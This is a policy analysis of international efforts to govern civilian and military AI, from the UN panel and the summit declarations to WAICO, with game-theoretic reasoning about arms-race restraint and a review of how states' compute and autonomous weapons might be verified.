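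The UN General Assembly's earlier resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Neither resolution covers how the two domains affect each other, such as how a commercial breakthrough in one country changes what its rival's generals fear.

The mandates are modest even within civilian AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research and write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its two co-chairs write a summary.

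A scientific panel could in principle reduce the fear that drives an arms race, because governments with a shared account of what AI can do have less reason to assume the worst about a rival. But this panel can only analyse existing research, and published research will not show what a secret military programme has achieved.

### What the panel and Dialogue produced in July 2026

The panel's 40 members took three months to write the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They warned that solid evidence about AI might reach governments too late to be used (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). They presented the report at the first full Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

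More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). They did not negotiate a treaty or commitments. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports general calls for governments to narrow the digital divide, cooperate on technology, protect human rights and move from abstract ethics to practical measures.

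Governments also had different priorities for the Dialogue from most other participants. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions, and IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing and access) first, while most other groups put safety first.

In Geneva, the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! found very little in governments' statements about a forum that could keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. It considered access to the technology the subject most likely to produce commitments. Wider access would help many countries but would not give the leading military powers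 a reason to slow down.

The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is slightly more ambitious. Its co-chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. But Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, told an audience in Geneva that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

### The American rejection

The United States had rejected the project ten months earlier. On 24 September 2025, at the Security Council's open debate on AI, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States argued that such control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments misuse AI. The next day, it stayed away from the Dialogue's launch event.

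According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States was alone in pushing back, while China strongly supported a global framework and sided with developing countries. China gave up little by supporting the Dialogue, because the mandate did not cover its military programmes and gave the UN no power over its companies.

The same is true for the United States. Its objection, like its vote against talks on military AI that November, makes sense mainly as a warning about later steps, since the "common understandings" planned for 2027 could become the basis for rules. CSIS also interpreted Kratsios as sceptical of voluntary compacts, but a year later he was promoting the voluntary Carolina Principles to the G20. This suggests that the administration objects less to voluntary texts that it writes itself.

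### Four summits and the question of rivalry

Britain began a separate series of summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the most advanced AI models and the catastrophic harm they might cause. Later hosts changed the summits' name and subject.

| Summit | Main subject | Endorsements of the main government text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety of the most advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU | Endorsed | Endorsed |
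| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris, February 2025 | Practical uses, access and sustainability | 62 countries, the African Union and the EU | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and wider access | 88 countries and international organisations | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was unusual for a text about catastrophic risk. The signatories agreed that many dangers cross borders and that governments should cooperate to understand them. They did not discuss whether governments might create such dangers themselves by rushing to keep up with one another.

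Leading AI developers made the most direct promise of restraint at a meeting in Seoul. (This meeting was separate from the REAIM summit on military AI held there that September.) They said they would define the risks they considered intolerable and, in the extreme, would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise addressed competition between companies, but a company might find it hard to keep if its own government pressed it to stay ahead of a foreign rival. Bruun and colleagues report that some participants in Paris regretted having no clear opportunity to follow up on the promise.

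The Paris declaration set out six priorities, including wider access, jobs, sustainability and better coordination of international governance. One included avoiding market concentration, but this concerned competition between companies. France dealt with weapons in a separate declaration.

Rivalry between states was still obvious in Paris. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that the United States intended to remain the leader in AI, and the American delegation refused to sign the declaration. Observers attributed the refusal to the new administration's opposition to regulation. Britain, which had started the series of summits, also refused. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. Some commentators suspected that Britain was following the United States. If the official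 explanation is right, however, Britain declined to sign partly because the declaration left out security.

The New Delhi summit attracted the most endorsements, with 88. The United States returned and China also endorsed the declaration, but the text was voluntary and focused on spreading the benefits of AI. The summits gained signatures as they moved away from the dangers that had prompted the first one. They may still have kept officials in touch, but the endorsements are not evidence that governments had come closer to limiting competition.

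### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 China proposed an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva Dialogue ended. The signatories include China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. No major Western democracy signed, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. It describes WAICO as an effort to build infrastructure and skills in developing countries, alongside the UN's work rather than within it.

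The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization will have its headquarters in Shanghai. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, helping different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The summary of the agreement in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention armed forces. The stated aim is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

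Xi Jinping came closer to the subject in a speech the next day. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he called for AI to remain under human control and opposed stretching the idea of national security or placing one country's security above that of others. His remarks on security were probably aimed at US chip export restrictions, which Washington justifies on security grounds. The speech did not commit China to any limit on its own forces.

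Guterres attended and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Trump administration is unlikely to view it as favourably. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies and for an "enduring global alliance" of countries that use American AI. If each power gathers partners around its own standards, civilian governance becomes another part of the competition. Poorer members might still gain useful training and technology from the organisation.

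### Whether the line between civilian and military AI can hold

Supporters of separating the two subjects can point to what happened at the UN. UN members approved the panel and Dialogue without a vote in August 2025. About three months later, the United States and Russia voted against three days of informal talks on military AI. If the sponsors had put both subjects into one resolution, they would probably have lost the consensus and perhaps the panel too. The Council of Europe and the EU would have faced legal as well as political obstacles to including defence.

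Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a policy paper based on 714 documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, argues more broadly for working one field at a time, because practical results in each field allow progress without a comprehensive agreement on principles. This is sensible for fields like medical AI, where governments can agree on testing standards without first resolving their military disputes.

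Excluding military uses from civilian rules works less well for general-purpose models. A bank can use a model that is very good at finding software flaws to repair its own systems, and a military cyber unit can use the same ability to break into an enemy's. The model has no separate civilian and military parts that regulators could treat differently. European rules may require the developer to assess the danger before selling the model, but they do not govern what the cyber unit then does with it. If the unit trains its own model for purely military use, the developer's duties do not apply either.

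Governments treat civilian and military AI as separate fields when negotiating limits, yet their own industrial plans cover both. The American AI Action Plan covers private innovation and data centres, and also says the United States must "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces". The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy includes command-and-control systems and highly secure computing for defence among its aims, which Bruun and colleagues describe as a departure from the EU's usual practice of keeping civilian and military AI apart.

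Leaving out military uses was a reasonable concession to get civilian rules, and most of those rules are useful for reasons unrelated to war. But the arrangement has a serious gap as a way to restrain an arms race. Other forums can take up the military uses that these agreements omit, and several have, but none has a clear mandate to deal with the race to build more capable general-purpose models. Governments worry about that race partly because of what their rivals' armed forces could do with the models.

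The UN could narrow this gap without regulating weapons, for example by letting the panel assess the military implications of civilian AI advances. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during the session that starts in September 2027. Supporters would then have to decide whether a wider mandate justified reopening a text that the United States did not block in 2025 but might well oppose now.

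## Why these commitments have limited binding force

No agreement reached since 2016 legally limits the military AI of the United States, China or Russia. The main binding texts on AI exclude defence, and the international texts on military AI are voluntary. The larger causes are that each power expects to gain if it builds military AI while its rivals hold back, and that none can reliably check what the others are doing. Vetoes, vague definitions and changes of government also contributed.

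| Case | Subject | How governments decide | Legal status | United States, China and Russia | Checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI texts, 2019–2026 | Civilian AI and other new technologies | Consensus | Political | All three, though the US missed the 2025 summit | None by the G20; a university group scores some promises |
| CCW elements, September 2026 | Autonomous weapons | Consensus | Not binding | All three accepted them | None |
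| General Assembly resolutions, December 2025 | Autonomous weapons, military AI, nuclear command | Majority | Recommendations | US and Russia voted against all three texts; China opposed none | None |
| REAIM Pathways, 2026 | Military AI | Each state endorses or declines | Political | None of the three | Voluntary exchanges |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI | Each state endorses or declines | Political | US only | Each state's own defence staff |
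| Lima and Shenzhen understandings, 2024 and 2026 | Nuclear use; major military actions | Two presidents agree | Political | US and China, though only US officials have described the Shenzhen limit | None |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Allies' military AI | Consensus | Political | US only | A review board that cannot overrule members |
| Belén, CARICOM and Freetown texts, 2023–2024 | Autonomous weapons | Agreement within a region | Political | None of the three | None |
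| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | AI outside defence | Each state decides whether to ratify | Binding on states that ratify | US signed; China and Russia did not | Parties report to one another |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | AI outside defence | EU governments and Parliament vote | Binding in the EU | None of the three is a member | Regulators, who can impose fines |

### Vetoes and majorities

The consensus rule is the most visible obstacle to binding commitments but probably not the main one, because forums without vetoes have not produced firmer commitments from the main powers. Objections at the November 2026 conference did keep the word "negotiate" out of the CCW's new mandate. But nobody could veto the REAIM Pathways, and they are still voluntary and were not endorsed by any of the three powers. In December 2025 the General Assembly outvoted the United States and Russia three times in one day,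 but the texts it adopted do not bind either country.

A government that cannot veto an agreement it dislikes can stay out of it, as the United States, Russia and China did with the landmine ban. Changing the voting rule can therefore affect how strict an agreement is and who signs it, but does not bind governments that refuse. The Security Council can bind states that object, but all three countries have vetoes there.

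Consensus can also produce binding law. In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers, which no major armed force depended on at the time. The consensus rule blocks an agreement only when an important government already wants to refuse it, so the rule does not explain that government's reasons for refusing.

### Changes of government

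The United States has changed its position the most. Under President Biden it wrote the Political Declaration, but under President Trump it declined to endorse the REAIM text and voted against UN resolutions.

The change also removed a domestic rule that an international agreement might have built on. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a set amount of computing, and operators to report very large clusters of chips. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order had shown such reporting was practical, although nobody had tested whether the figures would be accurate if a company tried to cheat.

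Elections help explain why voluntary texts lost American support, but they are a weaker explanation for the lack of binding ones. The Biden administration did not want a treaty on autonomous weapons either, and in 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. Russia and China have each had the same leader since the CCW's expert talks began in 2014.

A treaty would be only somewhat harder for a new government to abandon than a declaration. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

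### Disputed definitions and military exclusions

Governments argued for years about which weapons count as autonomous. According to Bruun and colleagues, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted in the 2025 talks on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to include "identify", while Britain, New Zealand, Panama and Switzerland did not.

Bruun and colleagues trace these disputes to governments' interests in how much a future agreement would cover. For example, a state that relies on guided missiles has reason to prefer a definition that clearly excludes them.

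In September 2026 the main military powers accepted a common characterization of autonomous weapons, but in November the CCW still did not open treaty negotiations. The lack of a definition was therefore not the main obstacle, at least for these weapons. Governments still have no agreed definition of military AI as a whole.

Vagueness helps explain why governments settle for political commitments. Each can endorse "appropriate" human involvement and interpret the word in its own way. In a treaty, the same word would lead to disputes about who had violated the agreement.

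The strongest existing rules exclude armed forces. The EU and the Council of Europe had legal reasons for leaving defence out, but the G7, a group of wealthy democracies that regularly discusses security, did not. Jagtiani and Sabatino found nothing about defence in the G7's 2023 Hiroshima framework, which contains principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its passages on security concern terrorists and criminals.

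Governments exclude military AI from AI agreements partly because they are already unwilling to accept limits on it. These exclusions cannot explain why governments have not written separate binding rules for military AI in forums that could adopt them.

### Restraint as a calculation

The Dutch defence minister called the problem a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple version, two rival states consider limiting some kind of military AI, and each outcome has a value to each state:

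- If both hold back, each gets 3, because they save money and face less risk of an accidental war.
- If both build up, each gets 2.
- If one secretly builds while the other holds back, the cheater gets 4 and the other gets less than 2, say 1.

Suppose neither state can detect cheating. If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If its rival builds, the state gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Each state therefore builds regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both get 2 when both could have had 3 by holding back.

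Now suppose that a state that cheats is caught with probability *p*. Its rival then starts building too, so the cheater gets 2. With probability 1 − *p* the cheating stays secret and pays 4. On average, cheating is worth:

2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*

Restraint is worth 3 and cheating is worth 4 − 2*p*, where *p* is the chance that inspectors catch a cheater, so restraint holds when *p* is at least 0.5. Cheating is worth 3.6 if inspectors would catch one cheater in five and 2.4 if they would catch four in five, so restraint holds only in the second case.

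Making a commitment legally binding helps only if the treaty makes detection more likely, for example by providing for inspectors, or makes cheating less attractive through penalties or disgrace. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons is legally binding but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a large secret weapons programme. By contrast, Russia, the United States and China stopped explosive nuclear tests between 1990 and 1996 and then refrained for decades, although the treaty banning all such tests has never entered into force. Seismic stations can detect all but very small underground explosions, and the United States has accused Russia and China of secretly conducting tests of that size.

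The required probability depends on what is at stake. If undetected cheating were worth 6 instead of 4, *p* would have to be at least 0.75. A government that believes AI will decide the next war therefore needs much better inspection before it can accept limits. If both sides came to fear an uncontrolled build-up so much that it was worth only 1 to each, a probability of one third would be enough. A serious accident could have that effect even if inspection did not improve.

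### What the calculation leaves out

Inspectors can also accuse a state that has kept its promise. If this happens with probability *f* and ends the agreement, restraint is worth 3 − *f*, and *p* must be at least (1 + *f*)/2. If *f* is 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Inspectors who act on weaker evidence catch more cheaters but usually raise more false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that a state caught cheating keeps no advantage. If its head start raised its payoff from 2 to 3, even certain detection would leave it no worse off than if it had held back. This is a problem with AI because an army can install new software on thousands of machines before anyone notices.

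The most serious omission is that some governments may not want mutual restraint. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 2 and mutual build-up at 3, because it is catching up with a rival or needs autonomous drones for a war it is already fighting. It would not hold back even if inspection were perfect. Russia, which is fighting a drone war in Ukraine, may be in this position. If so, other governments would have to offer it something else in return for restraint.

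Governments also do not know their own payoffs precisely. Jagtiani and Sabatino warn that relative military strength is harder to judge when it depends on software that outsiders cannot examine. The calculation also covers only two states and one decision. Rivals that expect to deal with each other for decades may hold back to protect later agreements, but fear that a third country will build may make both less willing to hold back.

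### Why military AI is hard to inspect

Fujimoto and Benz see no AI equivalent of the objective measurements that inspectors used under the INF Treaty. Inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25. By Fujimoto and Benz's account, the two looked identical from outside but had different warheads, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from them. Any trained expert could check the result against an objective standard. Researchers can partly examine how a neural network works, but their methods are not mature enough to give results that all experts would accept.

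Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors can watch workers cut up a missile, but if a government deletes a targeting program in front of them, it can keep another copy on a memory card.

Autonomous weapons are especially hard to inspect because the same machine can operate with or without autonomy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that most drones still need a continuous link to an operator. If jamming or hills cut that link, most become useless. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to add software that lets a drone finish an attack alone.

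Suppose a brigade has 200 drones that soldiers fly by radio, and technicians load a program that lets the drones choose their own targets when the signal fails. Inspectors who visit afterwards would find the same drones, with the same cameras, processors and explosives. If the brigade had warning of the visit, it could restore the old program beforehand and reload the new one once the inspectors left.

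Inspectors could ask to read the code, but someone who knows how a drone recognises a tank may be able to work out how to disguise one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that states have historically insisted that inspections must not reveal secrets that would endanger their security. In September 2026, Turkey said the CCW report obliges nobody to share source code.

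Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons, and that AI may change substantially during negotiations. Inspectors would therefore need access to companies as well as military bases, and the rules would need to be flexible enough to cover systems that did not exist when the talks began.

### Monitoring chips and data centres

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, calls trusted verification one of the most important ways to reduce the risks of a race over the most advanced AI. Most recent research on verification focuses on the chips used to train and run advanced models, because they are physical, use a lot of electricity and come from only a few manufacturers.

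Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how a state uses its chips:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that compare a data centre's power use with the work its owner has declared;
- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary spying.

The last three methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie. States determined to cheat could probably get around the technical methods until engineers solve several remaining problems.

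Using several methods could raise the chance of detection. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of exposing a violation, the three that rely on people would together have a 49 percent chance, just under the threshold in the calculation above, and all six would have a 74 percent chance. In practice, the methods would not be fully independent, since a government that could silence its engineers might also be able to tamper with its sensors.

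A state that wanted to cheat would also look for the weakest part of the system. Baker and colleagues note that excellent monitoring of known data centres is of little use if a state can hide another one. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations at declared sites but find only 30 percent of secret sites, the state would build a secret site and face only a 30 percent risk of being caught.

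Ansari examined 20 hardware-based methods and found that those most needed for a treaty are the least developed. Data centres already measure their power use. Software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy where operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Counters inside chips would need 18 months to four years of development and about four more years to become widespread. By then chip production may have spread to more countries, which would make them harder to impose.

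Ansari suggests aiming for inspection devices that show when someone has tampered with them, a standard comparable to that of international nuclear inspections. The devices do not have to be impossible to defeat, which fits the calculation, in which restraint requires a good chance of detection but not certainty.

### How far these methods would reach military systems

Monitoring chips would work best for the largest general-purpose models. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months and acknowledge that much smaller systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes. For example, an army could use a small cluster, outside international monitoring, to train a program that recognises armoured vehicles in drone video.

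*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers ways to find computing hardware, check that known hardware is not running a large training project, and confirm that tests of a model are genuine. None of these methods would show whether a drone in service can choose its own targets.

Another approach is to examine the work inside laboratories. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that organisations likely to carry out restricted research declare themselves to inspectors. An AI system would read their code, experiment logs and documents and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Auditors would also work full time inside selected organisations, as federal inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. The proposal has two weak points: inspectors must make sure that the review happens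 every time and that nobody has tricked or corrupted the AI.

A weapons laboratory could use the same procedures, but its government would have to let foreign auditors, or software they trusted, into some of its most secret buildings. The government might be more willing to show inspectors its training manuals, test procedures and rules for approving attacks. Inspectors could learn from these documents what soldiers are supposed to do, but not whether they follow the rules in battle.

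Logs could provide some of that evidence. A drone could record its software version, what its camera saw and who authorised the attack. But the owner keeps the log and might alter it, and a drone that explodes on impact destroys any record it has not transmitted. Jamming, the main reason for making drones autonomous, also prevents them from transmitting these records.

The most direct method is to inspect the weapon. CSET's *AI Verification* considers how to determine whether a machine such as a military drone contains AI and which functions the AI can control. Inspectors might, for instance, look for a connection between the onboard computer and the firing mechanism. Removing that connection would be a more reliable safeguard than a software setting, but many drones need it to relay the human operator's order to fire.

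| Method | What it could show | Reach into military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring chips and power use | Large training projects | Good for the largest models, poor for small programs on weapons |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Hidden programmes of any size | Wide, but weak against small, loyal teams |
| Auditors and AI review of code | Restricted work at declared sites | Good only if governments open military laboratories |
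| Sealed logs | What happened in a particular attack | Direct, but only if the record survives and the owner shares it |
| Inspecting the weapon | What its computer can control | Direct, but a later update may change the answer |

Research and diplomacy therefore concentrate on different problems. Inspection methods are most promising for large general-purpose models, but no forum has a clear mandate to limit these models for military reasons. Diplomats have spent most of their time on autonomous weapons, which are the hardest to inspect. A first verified agreement might be easier to reach on very large training projects than on drones, even though drones have been on the CCW's agenda for more than a decade.

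### The build-up since September 2026

On 30 September 2026, less than four weeks after the United States accepted the CCW report on autonomous weapons, Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would join the Pentagon's 11 combatant commands, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Hegseth's reason was that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it".

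A Pentagon memo of 30 November confirms the plan. Vincent (2026) obtained the memo and reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials are to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January, and the Autonomous Warfare Command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to bring together the armed forces and industry "to rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems on a large scale.

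The command does not exist yet. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise it. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, though its special budget and purchasing powers may require legislation. In case Congress delays, the memo notes that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

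Much of the build-up does not depend on the new command. The Department of War memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* shows that the Pentagon had already put its main drone and autonomy programmes under a single manager. The US Army has ordered faster work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems, and aims to field them by fiscal year 2028. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 required leaders of priority projects to show progress every month, with a first demonstration by users due within six months (Department of War, 2026).

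Under Hegseth's plans, the Pentagon will also use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to decide which autonomous systems to expand, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). States that endorsed the US Political Declaration promised rigorous testing throughout a system's life. Testing in combat is compatible with that promise in principle, because combat can expose faults that a test range misses. But a fault that would only destroy a drone on a test range can kill civilians in a town.

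Rivals are also learning from one another. In March 2026 a witness told the US Senate Armed Services Committee that Russia had gained an advantage from a specialised drone command that hunts artillery and supply hubs behind the front. The witness cited this as a reason for American forces to better unify their efforts. American planners were treating a rival's organisation as a lesson to apply, though Russia may not have directly inspired the new American command.

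The United States, Russia and China never agreed to build fewer autonomous weapons, so their build-up breaks no promise. It shows that existing commitments have not stopped the competition, but nobody can say whether the competition would have been faster without them.

### Whether voluntary norms change conduct

Supporters of voluntary texts say the texts work slowly and indirectly. In their account, an officer learns a principle in training, a procurement official writes it into a contract, and years later diplomats put it in a treaty. The high compliance scores for G20 promises are poor evidence of this, because members could earn them by attending meetings. Other evidence for each step is better, but none of it is conclusive.

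NATO's principles have led to an administrative change, the creation of a review board to help put them into practice, but have not yet affected combat. Some of the officials who met in 2024 to discuss the Political Declaration may also have taken home new methods of testing or legal review, but their attendance does not show that they did.

Procurement offers the clearest example of non-binding language later appearing in binding rules. Campaigners first used the phrase "meaningful human control". The European Parliament included it in a non-binding resolution in 2018, and it became part of the European Defence Fund's binding spending rules in 2021. This does not prove that the resolution caused the rule, since many of the same politicians supported both, or that the fund ever rejected a weapon because of the rule.

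Rivals have also turned voluntary statements into a treaty before. In 1963 the General Assembly welcomed American and Soviet statements that neither intended to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Four years later, the Outer Space Treaty made that restraint legally binding. Governments might do the same with the US–Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons. But neither superpower had much need for nuclear weapons in orbit, whereas AI that warns of an attack or finds targets is useful to every major armed force.

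The norm of human control over nuclear weapons has survived a change of US administration, but outsiders cannot tell whether it led the United States or China to alter a command system.

The evidence that these commitments change conduct would be stronger if, for example, an army endorsed the REAIM Pathways, began retesting software before using it in cities, and then delayed a system that failed. The survey by Bruun and colleagues and the studies by Horowitz and Kahn, RSIS and Turobov contain no such case. Some cases may remain secret. Armed forces rarely announce that they have dropped a feature, and an engineer who removes one may never mention that a declaration prompted the change.

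Voluntary practices could still make later limits easier to verify. If armed forces get used to keeping audit trails and recording which software each weapon runs, as the Pathways recommend, future inspectors will have records to examine. A treaty could then require governments to show those records after a disputed attack, which would be less intrusive than giving inspectors permanent access to their code.
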